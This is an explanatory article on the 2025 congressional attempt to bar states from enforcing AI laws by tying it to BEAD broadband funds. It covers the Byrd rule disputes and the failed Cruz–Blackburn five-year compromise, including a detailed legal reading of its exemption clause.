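# Ted Cruz's Broadband-Linked AI Moratorium and the Failed Five-Year Compromise with Marsha Blackburn

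## Background: a ban on state AI laws enters a budget bill

In the early summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban in May, inside the tax-and-spending bill that President Donald Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. In June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its firmest Republican critics, agreed with Cruz on June 29 to a five-year version that named child safety and likeness laws as exempt. She dropped the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, after state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had rallied against it, as Insurance Journal's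 *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) recounted.

Almost everyone involved called the proposal a moratorium, meaning a ban on states enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years. Cruz came to prefer "temporary pause". The proposal was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### What the House passed

The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending drew most of the attention. Before the vote, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium, but the attempt failed in the Rules Committee, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

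Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It defined automated decision systems very broadly, as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition would seem to cover an ordinary statistical credit score.

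The ban let states keep enforcing criminal penalties, an exception added late that a House committee spokesperson told IAPP was meant to protect the policing of child sexual abuse material. States could also enforce laws that remove obstacles to AI, such as laws that speed up permitting. The ban also exempted "generally applicable" laws, which govern conduct whether or not AI is involved, provided they treated AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job.

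That last exception was weaker than it looked because the drafters joined it with an "and" to the exception for laws that promote AI. On a literal reading, a law qualified only if its primary purpose was to promote AI and it also imposed no special burden on AI. No fraud statute has that primary purpose, so a state bringing a civil case over AI-assisted fraud would have had to argue that its statute did not "regulate" AI in the first place. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium, took that view of consumer protection law. If such laws did not target AI specifically, he said, "the states will be free to do that."

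Laws that did mention AI were at much greater risk. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), prepared for Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, lists such laws. Colorado's law, then due to take effect in February 2026, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. California was about to require developers to publish information about their training data. Seventeen states let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and Cantwell expected the moratorium to suspend those clauses while leaving the rest of each privacy law in force. Under the moratorium's criminal exception, a prosecutor could still charge someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but the person depicted might lose the right to sue. Cantwell was less sure about Tennessee's ELVIS Act of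 2024, which protects a person's voice and likeness from unauthorized imitation, and wrote only that laws of this kind "could be preempted" because they single out AI. States could still pass new AI laws under the moratorium, but Cantwell doubted that many would if they could not enforce them.

Estimates of how many state laws the moratorium would have affected vary. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* reports that states passed 99 AI-related laws in 2024 and another 61 by mid-May 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group opposed to the moratorium, found at least 200 automation-related laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* gives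 a figure of about 1,000, but that includes pending bills, most of which would never have become law, so it is a poor guide to how many laws the moratorium would have blocked on its first day.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because it takes 60 to end debate, and Republicans had 53. Reconciliation bills, which change federal spending and revenue, can pass with a simple majority because debate on them is limited by rule. This makes it tempting to add provisions that have nothing to do with the budget. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 extraneous items in that year's reconciliation bill and proposed a rule against them, which the Senate adopted 96 to 0.

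The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six ways a provision can break the rule, two of which matter for the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending or revenue nor the "terms and conditions" under which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A rough practical test for terms and conditions is whether removing the condition would change the spending estimate. Grant eligibility rules usually pass.

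A senator has to object to enforce the rule. If the objection succeeds, the offending text is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the text then takes 60 votes, the threshold the majority party was using reconciliation to avoid. The Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises the presiding senator on these objections. Elizabeth MacDonough held the post in 2025. Before a bill reaches the floor, her office also reviews the draft with Senate staff, a process known as the "Byrd bath". The office's advice is not binding, but objections usually succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) reports that the Senate had considered 83 objections under the rule since 1985 and upheld 73 of them at least in part.

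None of this binds the House, so a flat ban could pass there. Its prospects in the Senate looked poor. The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems, but no state would have received any of that money, and whether Colorado enforced its discrimination law would not have affected how the department spent it. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single national rule, told Fortune (2025) that he was unsure the ban could get through Senate procedure.

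Ben Winters, who had worked in Biden's Justice Department, also thought the Byrd rule would probably stop the ban. But The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported in mid-May that he thought Republicans might get around the rule by connecting the ban to the $500 million and arguing that limiting state regulation was essential to spending it. Cruz did something similar three weeks later, with a different $500 million. A committee aide acknowledged in Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* that the Byrd rule had prompted the change.

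### The broadband program

Cruz chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it $42.45 billion, the largest single federal investment in broadband to date. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, runs the program. NTIA makes grants to the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and five territories, which pass the money on to the companies that build the networks.

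The U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment* allocates an initial $100 million to each state and divides most of the remaining money by each state's share of the country's "unserved" locations, meaning homes and businesses that cannot get download speeds of 25 megabits per second and upload speeds of 3. Texas had the largest allocation, $3.3 billion. The program therefore matters most to rural places with poor connections, many of which elect Republicans.

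By June 2025 the states had been waiting three and a half years for federal broadband money and had very little to show for it. NTIA announced in December 2024, on its page *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*, that it had obligated the full $42.45 billion, legally committing it to the recipients. To spend the money, a state needs NTIA's approval of an initial proposal, then has to settle challenges over which locations qualify, choose its builders and win approval of a final proposal. Three states had finished this process by January 2025. On June 6, the day after Cruz's committee released its text, NTIA rewrote the program's rules, rescinded those three approvals and told every state to run another round of bidding.

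The Commerce Department inspector general's *NTIA Broadband Programs* (2025) found that, as of June 30, states and territories had drawn down $268.6 million of the $41.6 billion awarded to them, or 0.65 percent. None of it had yet paid for a deployment project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). (NTIA did not approve the last of the final proposals until August 25, 2026, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026).) A state still waiting for nearly all of its money would be nervous about any new condition that might affect it. Cruz said the condition attached only to an additional $500 million, but Cantwell said it put the original $42 billion at risk.

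### The case for a moratorium

Cruz's committee made its argument in a short paper, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. The committee wrote that the country that leads in AI will shape the century, and that the United States could lose that lead to China if companies had to work under an "unworkable patchwork" of conflicting state laws. It also considered it unfair for any one state to write the rules on AI for everybody else. A large state can in effect do this because a company will seldom build one model for California and another for Ohio, even though people in Ohio can't vote in California's elections.

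Business groups also raised the cost of compliance. In *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the committee's collection of statements, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called complying with many state regimes on a "paper-thin budget" a complete barrier to entry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also expected small businesses to suffer most. This is plausible, since a fixed legal cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget, but none of the statements estimated the cost, and several of the state laws that worried the industry most had not yet taken effect.

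Obernolte had a more political argument, and I think the most interesting one on that side.

Obernolte said state legislatures feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and their resistance had helped stop a federal privacy law the year before. On this view, every year of state lawmaking makes a national standard harder to pass, so a freeze on state laws has to come first.

### The case against

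Opponents answered that there was no national standard to wait for. Section 43201 would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a federal rule or setting a deadline for Congress to write one. At a hearing on deepfakes in May, Blackburn had said that until Congress passed something that preempted the states, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things." She was thinking of the ELVIS Act, which matters a good deal to Nashville's musicians. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune that if Washington doesn't act and the states aren't allowed to, Congress has in effect decided to "prioritize innovation over everything else".

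The other main objection was federalism. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the moratorium. On June 26 NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, sent congressional leaders a letter of "strong opposition" on behalf of states, cities and counties. The next day seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the same leaders to strip the provision and let states be "the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be". The governors praised the rest of the bill and accepted that the US was competing with China on AI, so it was hard to dismiss them as opponents of the president's agenda. The signers included the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of the letter's recipients, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

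The governors overstated their case when they wrote that the provision would take away any state's right to regulate AI "in any way". The House version exempted criminal law, and Cruz insisted that the Senate version would not affect technology-neutral laws. But their central complaint did not depend on the exaggeration, because one of their own examples, Utah's rule that a business must disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, is neither criminal nor technology-neutral.

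Both sides said they wanted federal rules eventually, but much of their disagreement was over whether to block state laws first. Supporters of the ban thought Congress would act only once states could no longer regulate AI, while opponents thought it would not act at all without pressure from the states.

### The votes in late June

Republicans could lose only three votes on the bill, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking a 50–50 tie. The Texas Tribune reported on June 27 that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats appeared ready to support an amendment removing the moratorium, and it named four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Hawley had already promised to force a vote. If every Democrat and all four Republicans voted for the amendment, it would get 51 votes, exactly enough to pass.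 If Blackburn voted against it, it would fail on a 50–50 tie.

Other Republican senators discussed the dispute in interviews for Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. Steve Daines of Montana saw good arguments on both sides. Chuck Grassley of Iowa leaned toward Cruz, comparing AI to farm products that face different rules in every state. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who said she was for states' rights "almost 100% of the time", would probably stay with Cruz if Tennessee's ELVIS Act really was safe. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted uniformity but had heard Blackburn's warning about copyright, and was waiting to see whether she and Cruz could resolve the dispute. Cruz said the text did not affect the Tennessee law "in any way".

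## Tying the moratorium to broadband money, and the Parliamentarian's review

Unlike a ban, a condition on federal money lets a state keep its laws by refusing the grant. A state that takes the grant and breaks its terms loses money. Cruz needed the moratorium to work as a condition because the Byrd rule allows for the terms and conditions of federal spending. His first draft, released on June 5, did not work this way.

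TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints that draft in full. Cruz wrote the moratorium into the law that governs BEAD. Subsection (q) contained the moratorium. Subsection (p) barred NTIA from obligating money to states that did not comply, and subsection (g)(3)(B) let NTIA deobligate those states' grants, meaning withdraw money it had already committed.

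The June 5 version of (q) provided that for ten years "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" a law regulating AI. An eligible entity is a state or territory, so (q) covered all of them. A state that gave up its entire broadband grant would still have violated federal law by enforcing its AI rules. In effect, Cruz had kept the House ban and added a financial penalty. *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also treated this draft as a standalone ban that was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule.

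The penalty could have been very large. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out the next day that NTIA had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, so the power to claw back that money mattered more than the power to withhold future money. Cruz's office later said repeatedly that he had turned away from this approach, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025).

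The funding rules changed a good deal over the next three and a half weeks:

| | June 5 draft | June 25 draft | June 29 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| States bound by (q) | All | Those to which NTIA obligated any BEAD money after enactment | Those to which NTIA obligated part of the new $500 million |
| Money (p) withheld from states that did not comply | Any BEAD money | Any BEAD money | The new $500 million |
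| Money NTIA could take back under (g)(3)(B) for breaking the moratorium | Any BEAD grant | Any BEAD grant | Any BEAD grant, if the state had taken part of the new $500 million |
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |

### The June 25 draft and the Utah example

By June 25 the moratorium had become a "temporary pause", and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described an "optional $500 million state AI program". In its one-page case for the plan, the committee promised that the pause would apply "If - and only if" a state chose to take some of the new money. Such a state would also have to use bulk-purchase contracts that NTIA negotiated for AI infrastructure, or show that its own contracts were at least as good. The draft set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating the NTIA contracts.

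The new version of (q) bound only states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law, so a state's duty now began when it received money. But because Cruz was inserting these words into the BEAD statute, "this section" referred to the whole statute, and so to the whole program. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, noted in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that a cross-reference to the new appropriation would have limited the condition to the $500 million.

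Cruz's side replied that the timing resolved this concern. NTIA had finished obligating the original money in 2024, so only the new $500 million was left to obligate. A spokesperson for his office told Broadband Breakfast that "CBO has confirmed this applies only to the unobligated $500M" (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). The reading by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, is some evidence for Cruz's interpretation, but it would not have stopped NTIA or a court from reading the words differently.

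In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell tried to show how existing BEAD grants could still fall under the moratorium. She used Utah, which had a $317 million BEAD grant and the AI disclosure law that the Republican governors had also cited. In her example, Utah wants none of the new $500 million and wants to keep enforcing that law.

Cantwell first argued that every state, including those that had not asked for new money, would have to certify in its BEAD reports that it complied with (q). On its own, this requirement looks fairly harmless. If NTIA obligated no more money to Utah, for example, (q) would not bind the state, and Utah could honestly certify that it was complying. The Center for American Progress worried that NTIA might reject the certification anyway, leaving the state with little recourse except a lawsuit.

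Cantwell also argued that (p) would freeze the $317 million. Utah had not yet awarded the money to the companies, called subgrantees in the BEAD law, that would build the networks. The June 25 version of (p) barred obligating money "for expenditures of" a state, "or any other subgrantee", that was not in compliance. Cantwell took this to cover Utah's own awards to those companies. Cruz's office could answer that "obligated" referred to NTIA's commitments to the states, which NTIA had already made. I don't think the wording settles which reading is correct.

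Her best argument was that NTIA could take back the $317 million and offer it to Utah again after the bill became law. The moratorium would then be a condition of the money. If Utah refused, NTIA could send the money to states that had agreed to stop enforcing their AI laws.

NTIA would need a reason to take back, or "deobligate", the money. Cantwell thought it could cite Utah's failure to comply with (q), but (q) might not yet bind Utah. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, pointed out that NTIA could also deobligate a grant for poor performance or wasteful spending. Those grounds had nothing to do with AI, and the draft let NTIA define them in advance. Once NTIA had the money back, any new grant would be conditional on the pause.

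So Cruz was wrong that a state could protect itself under the June 25 draft by declining the new money. Cantwell overstated her case when she wrote that states could not get their existing funds without certifying compliance, but she was right that all $42.45 billion was at risk.

NTIA might not have needed to deobligate any money. It still had to approve each state's final plan before releasing most of the funds, and Weiner noted that it adds new terms when it approves a plan. States would have found those terms hard to fight in court because BEAD decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, and judges review them under a standard that favors NTIA.

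Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Cruz's position harder to defend. On the day Cruz published the draft, Lutnick posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could do only if all 50 states opted in. Cantwell replied the same day in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), citing the post as evidence of the administration's intent.

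### Why a grant condition might pass the Byrd rule

In May, Weil argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025) that nobody could plausibly call the House ban a necessary term or condition of the Commerce Department's funding for computer systems.

Cruz had a better case, because his $500 million would help states deploy AI, and a state with heavy restrictions on AI would arguably get less for the money. The Senate Commerce Committee made this connection, writing that the pause would keep a state that took the funding from "hindering AI deployment". It also said the ten-year term matched the budget window for spending the money.

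The "merely incidental" test was a harder problem. Gabriel Weil cited two precedents from 2021, when Democrats controlled the Senate. CBO had found that a higher federal minimum wage would have substantial effects on the budget, but the Parliamentarian advised that these were incidental to a broad change in labor policy. She also advised against giving legal status to some undocumented immigrants, calling it a "tremendous and enduring policy change" that outweighed its budgetary effects. Weil was writing about the House bill, but the precedents also weigh against Cruz's version, because stopping states from enforcing AI laws for a decade is a large change in policy and $500 million is small for a bill this size.

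The best reply is that a minimum wage binds every employer it covers, while a grant condition changes the law only in states that accept the grant. That distinction holds only if states can realistically refuse the money, so the dispute over which funds were at stake mattered for the Byrd rule as well as for state budgets.

### What the Parliamentarian decided

MacDonough gave her advice in private, and the public learned of it mainly from senators who opposed the moratorium. Jeff Merkley of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, announced on June 21 that the provision had passed her review, according to CFO Dive. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025) also relied on an announcement from Senate Democrats.

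The text that MacDonough approved was, in substance, the draft that Cruz published on June 25. Axios (2025) saw the approved text and reported on June 23 that it already called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and included the $25 million for contracts. Only the June 5 draft was public when she gave her approval. Cruz had told Roll Call that he would send her that draft, but nobody announced a ruling on it.

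Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a law firm's account, attributes the moratorium's clearance to the decision to tie its restrictions to federal spending. People familiar with the review told Axios that the $25 million had helped. Democratic committee aides said that CBO now estimated a small budgetary effect from parts of the provision themselves, and they believed that the whole $42 billion was at risk.

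The approval lasted less than a week. On June 26, Cantwell told Axios that "last night they said they had to re-write it" (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*). Hawley understood that MacDonough had reopened her review and called the move "unusual but wonderful". A person familiar with the matter said the problem was that the text did not make clear which money was tied to the pause. Cruz's spokesperson declined to discuss private consultations and suggested that this was wishful thinking by Democrats.

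Senate Democrats announced on June 27 that MacDonough would let the provision stay in the bill "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*. This was a partial win for both sides. Cruz kept the pause in the bill, but MacDonough's condition would have been unnecessary if his June 25 wording had clearly limited the pause to that money, as he said it did.

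Republicans released a revised bill the same day. The Center for American Progress found that the revision fixed nearly all the funding problems the group had identified. It is unclear from the Democrats' statement whether MacDonough had approved the revision's exact wording or had only told Cruz what the wording needed to achieve.

### What the June 29 text fixed

Cruz and Blackburn announced their compromise two days later. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, released by Blackburn's office, included the kind of cross-reference Weiner had recommended. Subsections (p) and (q) both now referred to "funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", the paragraph that appropriated the new $500 million. Only states that took some of that money would have to certify compliance, and (p) no longer included the language about subgrantees'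 expenditures.

Utah would have been much safer under this text. If it turned down the new money, subsection (q) would not bind it. NTIA could still take back the $317 million for poor performance, but the AI section would no longer attach the pause to that money when NTIA offered it again.

If Utah said yes, however, it would risk a lot for a small reward. The states would share the $475 million left after the $25 million for contracts, and Utah would get about $3.5 million if NTIA divided it in the same proportions as the original money. If Utah then enforced its disclosure law and NTIA decided that this broke the pause, NTIA could deobligate "grant funds awarded" to the state. Cruz and Blackburn did not limit those words to the new money, so the original $317 million would also be at risk. Bullock and Arnold had warned about the same power in the earlier draft, noting that even an unintentional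 violation could trigger it.

Cruz's office did not really dispute this. It maintained that a state could lose BEAD money only if it had taken the extra funds, and said the compromise was no different from the existing bill in that respect, according to *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025). This describes the text fairly, but it also concedes that a state accepting a few million dollars could risk its whole broadband grant. The provision arguably failed MacDonough's test, because the penalty applied to earlier BEAD money even though the pause applied only to states that took new money.

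By June 30, Cantwell had a different complaint. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she argued that Lutnick could make states take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they accepted it. The text did not expressly give him that power, but it put the $500 million into the existing program, with no separate application process and no stated right to decline the money. Her scenario is possible, especially because BEAD decisions are hard to challenge in court, but it depends much more on Lutnick's behavior than her Utah example did.

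Some Democrats also worried that AI projects would compete with broadband for the original money, because all three drafts added AI infrastructure to what BEAD funds could pay for. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico filed a motion to require the program to connect every home, business, library and school before paying for AI infrastructure, Communications Daily reported.

The narrower text also made the moratorium less likely to cover the whole country. States with few AI laws could take the money and give up very little, but a share of $475 million would probably not have persuaded California and Colorado, which had much more to give up. If they refused, the laws that the industry disliked most would have stayed in force. Putting the original $42.45 billion at risk would have given states a stronger reason to accept the pause, but MacDonough had ruled that out.

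### Lawsuits by private companies

Others besides NTIA might have been able to enforce the pause. Under (q), a state that had taken the money could not "enforce" its AI laws, and the text did not make the loss of funding the only remedy. Bullock and Arnold thought private parties could probably sue. They compared (q) to the Airline Deregulation Act, which also forbids states to enforce certain laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court let airlines use that act to block state enforcement.

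*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) describes how AI companies might use the pause in court. A company that expected a state to sue it could ask a federal court to declare that the pause protected it. If the state had already sued, the company could raise the pause as a defense. Either way, a judge could stop the state from enforcing its law, even if NTIA chose not to act against the state.

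For a state that took the money, a company's right to sue would make the pause look much more like the House ban. It also creates a problem under the Byrd rule. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a promise not to enforce AI laws could be a valid term of a grant, but they argued that a third party's right to sue could not. The company is not part of the agreement between NTIA and the state, and it might sue years after the state received the money. As a simple fix, they suggested making denial or withdrawal of the new funding the only penalty, but Cruz and Blackburn did not include this.

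Arnold and Bullock wrote on June 26 that MacDonough appeared not to have ruled on private lawsuits, and the Democrats mentioned only the money in their announcement the next day. On the afternoon of June 30, Arnold and Bullock thought the bill still had the problem.

There is no public sign that MacDonough reviewed the June 29 text as a whole. Its funding rules closely followed the revised bill, but the shorter term and new exemptions came after her last reported decision. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Cruz offered the text on the floor as amendment 2602, to replace the version already in the bill. Any senator could have objected to it under the Byrd rule. Earlier in the session, an amendment on teachers' expenses had won 54 votes but failed because Merkley had objected under a different budget rule, which took 60 votes to overcome. Amendment 2602 never faced such a vote, and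 Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists its withdrawal on July 1 with no ruling on it.

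## The five-year deal and the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause

Blackburn had asked for much more than she got. Axios (2025) reported that in the week before the deal she privately sent Cruz a plan for a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, civil torts and laws on children's online safety. That plan would have preserved Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an existing law, without a court having to decide what kind of law it was. Cruz dismissed the two-year pause, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He maintained that the ELVIS Act was safe anyway, but Tennessee's attorney general complained on June 27 that the "broad preemption" remained.

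The two senators settled on a five-year moratorium. The text released by Marsha Blackburn's office let states continue to enforce laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It had no exemption for existing AI laws. Axios quoted Blackburn as saying that Cruz had agreed to "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Before ten that evening, Bullock and Arnold published an analysis concluding that the text probably failed to protect those laws.

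### How the exemption changed

The House, June 5 and June 29 texts all exempted "generally applicable" laws without defining the term. Cruz's committee preferred "tech-neutral", which is close to the ordinary meaning of "generally applicable".

| | Test for a generally applicable law | Separate exemption for criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | Must treat AI "in the same manner" as comparable systems | Yes |
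| June 5 draft | None beyond being "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" | No |
| June 29 text | Must address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" | No |

The June 29 sentence exempted requirements under a generally applicable law or regulation, such as one of the named kinds, or a body of common law, "that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden", AI systems "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation". Common law is law that judges have built up through their decisions, such as the law of negligence.

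Some of this wording may be older than the deal, because the drafters had probably named some kinds of law before Blackburn signed on. On June 25 the Senate Commerce Committee announced that its new text would exempt tech-neutral laws on consumer protection and intellectual property. Two days later it said the language "explicitly preserves" state authority over likeness and rights of publicity.

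The burden clause is harder to date. Bullock and Arnold treated it as new on June 29. But *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, quotes an unnamed draft in which the burden clause comes first and "such as a body of common law" comes last. That order matches neither the June 5 draft nor the June 29 text. If the unnamed draft dates from late June, Blackburn failed to get the burden clause removed, rather than giving it to Cruz in exchange for her list.

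The June 29 text fixed one problem in Cruz's June 5 draft, which TCAI reprints. That draft had kept an "and" from the House bill that, read literally, limited the exemption to laws that promote AI. The drafters had replaced it with "or" by June 29.

### The critics' argument

Bullock and Arnold made the fullest case against the new wording, and many advocacy groups repeated it the next day. It has four steps:

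1. The text exempts only generally applicable laws, and the named kinds of law are examples of these.
2. The burden clause applies to everything on the list, not just to common law.
3. A law aimed mainly at AI places a disproportionate burden on AI.
4. A state that took the money therefore could not enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

"Such as" normally introduces examples, so a company could argue that a child safety law written only for chatbots was not generally applicable and did not qualify for the exemption. Cantwell made a similar argument about robocalls in the Senate Commerce Committee's criticism of the deal. She thought laws like Arkansas's, which has restricted automatic dialing by telemarketers since 1981, would lose the exemption because they treat machines differently from human callers.

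Robocall laws were not on the list, however. For the kinds of law that were, it seems more natural to conclude that Congress had decided they counted as generally applicable. Courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, and naming child online safety laws would otherwise have achieved very little, because those laws are usually about particular technologies. The critics don't need to show that the listed laws were not generally applicable, because the burden clause could still block a law that a court accepted as such.

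Bullock and Arnold's argument from grammar is stronger. Judges sometimes apply a trailing phrase only to the last item in a list, as the Supreme Court did in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Court applied such a phrase to everything before it, partly because a comma set the phrase off. Cruz and Blackburn also put a comma before their burden clause, which Bullock and Arnold thought "strongly suggests" that the clause covers the whole list.

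The end of the sentence supports the same reading, since "the law or regulation" repeats the words that open the exemption and is an odd way to refer to a body of common law. Bullock and Arnold also argued from common sense that, because negligence law is already general, it would be strange to test it for unfairness to AI without also testing statutes written with AI in mind. The version that Orrick quotes avoids this ambiguity because the clause comes before any mention of common law.

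The third step is much less secure because Cruz and Blackburn did not say what a burden had to be disproportionate to. Critics compared the burden on AI with the burden on everything else. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, wrote that many laws against AI harms burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) told Senate leaders that such laws "burden AI systems by design". If that is the right comparison, the burden from a law aimed at AI would almost automatically count as disproportionate.

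A court could instead compare the burden with the law's purpose. A state could then restrict AI only as far as needed to protect singers or children. The closing words about a law's "broader underlying purposes" favor this reading. So does the fee rule in the same exemption, which required states to treat AI in the same manner as other systems that do a comparable job. The House bill, reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), applied that comparison to generally applicable laws as well. The drafters therefore had wording for comparing AI with other technology but did not use it in the burden clause.

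A company would reply that "undue" already rules out burdens greater than the purpose requires, so "disproportionate" must add something. Because "or" joins the two words, a law that failed either test would lose its exemption. Both readings are reasonable, so the critics were too confident in their prediction. But it is hard to dispute Bullock and Arnold's more modest claim that the wording would "almost certainly create litigation" even if other readings were possible.

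### R Street's defense

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the deal. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, it argued that the list only clarified "what was already true". It said the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable law, including civil rights law, product recall powers and common law remedies, and that the senators had only added examples.

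Supporters certainly intended that, but the earlier texts did not clearly achieve it. Weil had written that the House text did not appear to support the claim, and Cruz's June 5 draft had the same misplaced "and". R Street undersold the deal on this point, because the June 29 text was the clearest of the three.

The R Street Institute's brief answer on the burden clause was "I do not read it that way." An earlier version of its commentary suggested that critics might be scaring people about loopholes "where none exist", words the later version omits. Neither version offers another reading of the sentence. One possibility is that "may address" describes the named laws instead of limiting them, as though Congress had already found that such laws can deal with AI without an undue burden. This reading would protect all the named laws, but it would leave the burden clause with almost no effect.

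R Street was more worried about the states, which it expected to "contort" the exemption and pass laws that regulated AI "without calling it such". Tennessee had already shown how a legislature might do this with its ELVIS Act, which never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

### Four cases under the June 29 text

Suppose Tennessee has taken some of the new money and a company challenges the ELVIS Act. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024) updated a 1984 law and gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice to include both a person's actual voice and a "simulation" of it. People can be liable for using someone's voice or likeness in advertising without consent, or for knowingly making an unauthorized voice or likeness available to the public. The act also allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes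 a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, if they know the person did not authorize it.

The statute also covers conduct that doesn't involve AI. An advertiser can break it with an ordinary photograph, and Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* notes that it reaches human soundalikes. Bullock and Arnold's claim that such laws "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs" is therefore wrong about this one. Their description better fits the provision on tools, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, said "takes direct aim at AI platforms". But that provision might not cover a general voice generator, because such a tool's main purpose is not to copy any one person.

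Much would depend on whether a court tested the act as a whole or one requirement at a time. The act as a whole would probably survive because it is a general likeness law, but its provision on tools could fail if tested alone. If that provision failed, a singer could still sue whoever released a fake song, but not the company that supplied the cloning software, which may be the only defendant worth suing. The burden clause concerns a law's effect on AI, not legislators' reasons for passing it. The coalition thought the act would fail because Tennessee wrote it in response to AI, but that is relevant only as background.

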